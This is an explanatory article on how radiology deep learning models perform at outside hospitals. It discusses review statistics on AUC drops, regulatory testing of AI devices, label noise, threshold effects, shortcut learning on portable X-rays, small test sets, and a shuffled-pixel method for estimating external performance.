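Radiologists had labelled the Stanford X-rays, so Chapagai and colleagues could see that their networks failed on edema there. Edema was present in 121 of the X-rays. DenseNet-121 detected one of these cases, but would have detected about 51 with the sensitivity it had at the NIH. A count like this doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an artifact or recognising one on a heatmap. Because it includes errors from every cause, it doesn't reveal which cause was responsible, and a network that relies on a shortcut can still get a good result.

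### How often performance falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies from 2015 to early 2021 that tested a deep learning algorithm on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) performed worse on outside data than on internal data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No study characteristic was associated with the size of the drop.

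Chance alone would make about half of the algorithms do slightly worse on outside data even if those data were no harder, so the 81% partly reflects chance. The 49% is better evidence of real losses, although chance contributes there too, since external datasets are typically smaller. Yu and colleagues also mention possible publication bias. If developers are reluctant to publish large failures, the true losses are bigger than reported.

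Newer reviews mostly report smaller losses. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found a median drop in AUC of about 0.03. They screened 318 records and excluded 211 for lack of an external test, and only six studies of CT and MRI scans met their criteria. Two meta-analyses from 2026 found no significant difference between internal and external AUCs. The average AUC was 0.86 in internal tests and 0.84 in external tests in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence*, and 0.91 and 0.88 in *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas*, a type of brain tumour.

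There is little sign of steady improvement, though. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a 2026 review, found that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external ones trended downwards. Such averages are a weak guide to how any one model will perform at another hospital, because not every model has an external result. The review had 27 internal validation sets and 16 external ones, and the models that developers chose to test elsewhere may have been better to begin with.

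### How many authorised products report a test at several sites

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 5, 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. About three quarters of such devices are for radiology. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to analyse the public summaries of 1,227 devices authorised up to July 2025. The share of summaries that mentioned testing at two or more sites rose over the years from 20% to more than 50%. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers on this point matched human labels for 86% of the 130 summaries used to check it.

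A test at two hospitals isn't necessarily external, because both may have supplied training images. Outsiders can seldom check this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 127 of the 691 devices authorised up to 2023 (18%) had a summary that gave the locations of the study sites.

It isn't clear how many devices had any clinical test. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found a clinical performance study for 56% of 903 devices, and for another 24% it found an explicit statement that there was none. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) counted clinical testing for only 29% of 717 radiology devices, presumably using a stricter definition.

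In Europe, the evidence manufacturers submit is not public, so Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2025) looked for published papers on 173 certified products. They found none for a third of the products. Among the newer papers, 41% used data from several centres, up from 30% in an earlier review, but only about 10% used data from more than one country.

### When the result changes for other reasons

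Chapagai and colleagues' results went in opposite directions at the two outside sites. The collections don't label the same findings, so each AUC from outside the NIH is compared with its own NIH figure.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the labels | Program reading reports | Three or five radiologists | Five radiologists |
| AP images | 38% | 84% | None |
| Median age | 48 | 62 | 52 |
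| DenseNet-121, AUC (NIH, same findings) | | 0.824 (0.857) | 0.893 (0.829) |
| Transformer, AUC (NIH, same findings) | | 0.803 (0.844) | 0.886 (0.817) |

(The ages outside the NIH and Stanford's share of AP images come from only part of each collection.)

A network doesn't normally get better by moving to Vietnam. Chapagai and colleagues think the cleaner labels explain the rise. Let a be the share of X-rays labelled as diseased that are really healthy, and b the share labelled as healthy that are really diseased. If the errors are random, then

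measured AUC = ½ + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − ½)

Suppose DenseNet-121 had a true AUC of 0.893 at both places. Its measured AUC at the NIH would be 0.829 if a and b added up to about 0.16 there, which is plausible for labels that a program extracted from reports. But if a and b added up to 0.25, the true AUC at the NIH would be 0.94, and the network's true AUC would have fallen by almost 0.05 in Hanoi even though its measured AUC rose.

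Stanford's labels were also cleaner, yet the AUC fell there, so the true loss may be larger than 0.033. Two explanations fit the fall equally well. The Stanford patients were older and most had an AP image, which may make their X-rays harder to read. Or the networks may have used the projection as a cue at the NIH, which would have helped less at Stanford, where nearly all patients had the same projection.

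Milder disease lowers the AUC too. Suppose a hypothetical network ranks a patient with severe pneumonia above a healthy person 95% of the time and a patient with mild pneumonia 70% of the time. At a hospital where 80% of the cases are severe, its AUC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. Where only 40% are severe, it is 0.80. A different mix of healthy patients can have a similar effect. In one study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, a detector of neck fractures had a specificity of 94% internally and 70% in older trauma patients, while its sensitivity hardly changed. Suleman and colleagues suggest that ageing spines or poorer scans caused the drop.

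The edema result at Stanford is largely a problem of the threshold, because DenseNet-121 still ranked the patients well. The transformer found no case at all, but its AUC was still 0.76. Their scores at Stanford were nearly all below the threshold that the researchers had chosen on NIH images, and a lower threshold would have recovered many of the cases. Thresholds can also err in the other direction. The transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 0.495 at the NIH to 0.700 at Stanford. (A poorly fitting threshold doesn't rule out a shortcut. If something peculiar to the NIH images had been raising the edema scores, its absence would lower them everywhere else.)

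Researchers have to rule out the harmless causes one at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues tried to do for COVID-19 detectors.

### A second hospital with the same shortcut

As explained earlier, a network's reliance on portable X-rays may not show up at another hospital. It can even make the network look better than one that reads the lungs well, as in this example with invented numbers. At hospital A, which supplied the training images, 80% of pneumonia patients and 20% of the others have a portable X-ray. At hospital B the shares are 75% and 25%. One network ranks every portable X-ray above every other, and within each type it uses the lungs, with an AUC of only 0.65. It is right whenever the ill patient has a portable X-ray and the healthy one doesn't, and right 65% of the time when both have the same type:

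hospital A: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.65 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.85

hospital B: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.65 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.81

A competing network ignores the machine and reads the lungs with an AUC of 0.80 everywhere.

| Network | Hospital A (internal) | Hospital B (external) | Portable X-rays only, either hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the portable cue | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
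| Uses only the lungs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first network's gap of 0.04 is ordinary by the standards of the reviews, and the network still beats its competitor at hospital B. A buyer who compared external AUCs would choose it. Only splitting the results by machine, as in the last column, reveals its flaw. An external test misses reliance on chest drains in the same way.

The choice of test hospital can make this more or less likely. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) describes a network for dental X-rays whose performance dropped very little between two clinics. Both clinics used the same imaging system, so, as the paper acknowledges, the test could not measure the effect of changing devices. Hanoi was a stricter choice for testing reliance on the projection, because all of its X-rays are PA and a network can't use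 the projection to rank patients there. The high AUCs in Hanoi are therefore some evidence that Chapagai and colleagues' networks didn't rely heavily on the projection, though the cleaner labels may have hidden a drop in performance.

### A test set that isn't really new

Developers sometimes test on a pool of hospitals that includes the ones that supplied the training images. The network can then use the differences it learned between those hospitals, as the pooled pneumonia network did when it scored 0.931 on the combined test set. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls for developers to report results for each site as well as the pooled average, which would have revealed the problem in this case.

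Overlap can be hard to detect in public data. In *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024) trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from the GitHub collection and negative ones from Stanford. One of their test sets combined 152 positive images added to the collection later with negatives from a hospital in Brazil. They removed duplicates by filename and compared the web addresses the images came from. They found 17 new sources, but several websites had supplied images to both the training and test sets, and it was often impossible to tell which hospital or patient an image came from. They called this a weak external validation and built two more test sets. When a model scores higher on external data than on internal data, that is a reason to look for such overlap, and Yu and colleagues advise caution about such results.

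### Too few patients

Even a well-chosen hospital may have too few cases to reveal a loss in performance. The 720 Stanford X-rays included 19 with pneumonia, 16 with a pneumothorax and 10 with a lung lesion. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.85 measured on 16 ill and 704 healthy patients has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12. A loss of 0.10, which Yu and colleagues count as substantial, could easily go unnoticed. With 160 ill patients, the margin would be about 0.04.

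Scores on a small external test set can also be misleadingly high. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on rare findings in chest X-rays, every method scored higher on the external images from the NIH than on the internal ones from PadChest. The external set had only 79 images, which the organisers had not picked at random, and one of its six findings appeared in only one image. The competition scored methods by mean average precision, which rises when a finding is more common. Since each of the 79 images had one of the six findings, even a random ranking would average about 0.17. The organisers warn against concluding that external tests are easier.

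### Estimating the loss without a second hospital

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to predict the external result from the training hospital's data alone. They train one network normally and a second on images with shuffled pixels, like those Dack and Dai used. The method treats anything the second network achieves beyond guessing as a shortcut, because only the grey values remain in the shuffled images, and subtracts it:

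estimated external AUC = internal AUC − (shuffled AUC − 0.5)

These are the results for chest X-rays. The estimates can differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Trained on | Internal | Shuffled | Estimate | Tested on | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | CheXpert | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | NIH | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | MIMIC-CXR | 0.77 |
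| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | NIH | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | NIH | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | CheXpert | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 images | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Toronto hospitals | 0.64 |

Ong Ly and colleagues also tested CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and discharge notes. Across all the datasets, internal results were too high by an average of 0.20, and the estimates were too low by 0.04. The estimates had a smaller advantage for ordinary chest X-rays. In the first six rows, the internal AUC was off by 0.08 on average and the estimate by 0.03, and for the network trained on CheXpert alone, the internal AUC was the better predictor both times. The estimate was least accurate for heart traces, at 0.52 compared with an actual AUC of 0.70.

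The method assumes that what the shuffled network learns is useless elsewhere. This was nearly true, as the shuffled networks had an average AUC of 0.52 on shuffled images from other sites. But some diseases change the grey values, as fluid does when it whitens a lung, and the formula then subtracts real medical evidence. Shuffling also destroys shortcuts that depend on shape or position, so the formula would miss the metal token if two hospitals' letters differed in style but covered the same area with the same brightness.

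The table also shows that pooling training datasets can lower performance at another hospital. The network trained on MIMIC-CXR alone reached 0.73 on CheXpert, compared with 0.69 when the NIH images were added.

Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that developers could replace the shuffling with other edits, such as masking the lungs. A few months earlier, Haynes and colleagues had published such a test, in which they hid the lungs in the test images and checked whether their COVID-19 detectors could still tell the classes apart. Networks pretrained on everyday photographs relied more on the rest of the image than networks pretrained on chest X-rays, and their performance also dropped more on outside data. Unlike the shuffling method, this test ranks networks instead of predicting an AUC, but it would reveal a network's reliance on a letter in the corner of the image.

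### What a proper test costs

Labeling is probably the largest expense. Five radiologists read each of the 3,000 X-rays from Hanoi, for a total of 15,000 readings. Rare findings are more expensive to test. Edema appears in 2.2% of the NIH test images, so a hospital with the same rate would have to label about 2,300 X-rays to find 50 cases. Haynes and colleagues name privacy law and the shortage of skilled annotators as the main limits on medical data.

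Researchers who use another hospital's existing labels don't have to label the images themselves, but they have to accept that hospital's categories. Stanford's labels covered only some of the findings that Chapagai and colleagues had trained their networks to detect. The team also had to obtain the Hanoi images under an agreement for credentialed researchers, and processed them only on its own computer. Those 3,000 X-rays included no case of edema, so the Hanoi test, despite its excellent average AUC, could not have revealed the failure on edema that was obvious at Stanford.
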